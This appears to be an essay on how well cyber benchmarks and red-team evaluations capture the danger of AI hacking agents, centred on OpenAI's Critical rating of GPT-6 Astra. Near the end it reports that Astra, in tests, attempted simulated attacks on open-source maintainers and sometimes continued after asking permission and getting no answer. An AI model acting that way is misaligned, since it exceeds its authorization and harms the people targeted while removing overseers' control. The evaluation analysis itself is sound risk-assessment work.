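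Attackers can also improve an agent after the evaluators have finished. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that most audits ignore this possibility. An attacker can tell whether an exploit worked and has a financial reason to keep refining the agent. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes a test of 18 models by the consulting firm Booz Allen, which deliberately gave them no supporting software. Only Claude Mythos completed the intrusion, but the headline indicates that the ranking no longer held once an inexpensive program was added. A ranking of models tested without supporting software is a poor guide to what criminals with ordinary tools could do.

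These tests cover the defender's response less than any other factor. In Irregular's evaluation, Astra improved greatly at finding and exploiting flaws, but its score for evasion, presumably a measure of how well it avoids detection, rose only from 51 to 52 percent. If that pattern holds on real networks, a range without defenders exaggerates how much more dangerous the newer model is to a well-monitored company.

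Real incidents cannot yet fill this gap. The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These incidents show that attackers use AI against real organizations, but they do not show how much of the work the AI did or whether the attacks would have succeeded without it.

People can also respond very differently to similar scores. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' objection that GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of cyber benchmarks. The similar scores might mean that Anthropic overreacted or that others were too relaxed. The benchmarks cannot show which, because they do not measure how likely an attack is or how much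 harm it would do.

### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical

OpenAI had to make a decision based on such evidence in September 2026. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity in either of two ways, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. It can find unknown flaws in hardened systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or it can devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

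On August 7, OpenAI said that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra. It presented its evidence on September 1 (*GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, 2026). *GPT-6 Astra Scored 100% on an AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on the ExploitBench benchmark, compared with 78.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during OpenAI's tests. OpenAI says Astra used both flaws in working attacks on hardened systems, according to Penligent's *GPT-6 Astra Zero-Day*.

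The ExploitBench score is only partial evidence that success in a test carries over to real, hardened systems. The benchmark starts from known flaws, so a perfect score shows skill at exploiting flaws but not at finding them. The two new flaws are better evidence of discovery, though two cases are few to support a claim about hardened systems in general.

Irregular found that Astra could discover and exploit several unknown flaws in widely used products, but that this "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". For one of the successful attacks, on a browser, Irregular had switched off the sandbox that normally confines hostile web pages. An attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox. These results may conflict with OpenAI's rating, depending on how well protected a system must be to count as "hardened", which the published definition leaves open to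 interpretation.

There was therefore strong evidence that Astra was near the threshold, but weaker evidence that it had clearly crossed it. The later Zero Energy test matched the second route more closely, because AISI gave the models a goal and a hardened network without a planted path. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that the models' behaviour in that test supports OpenAI's assessment. But the test had no human defenders, and the agents started further inside the network than AISI had planned.

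A Critical rating describes Astra's capability. It doesn't predict whether attacks will succeed or describe how Astra behaves. Socket reports that in separate tests, Astra attempted simulated attacks on open-source maintainers and sometimes continued after asking for permission and getting no answer. A less skilled model could behave the same way and stay below the Critical threshold.

OpenAI had to choose its precautions without certainty. According to Goryachev, it released Astra to businesses with access switched off until an administrator turned it on. If OpenAI rated the model too high, some customers lost time, but the company could relax the limits later. It could not have undone any attacks that followed a rating that was too low.
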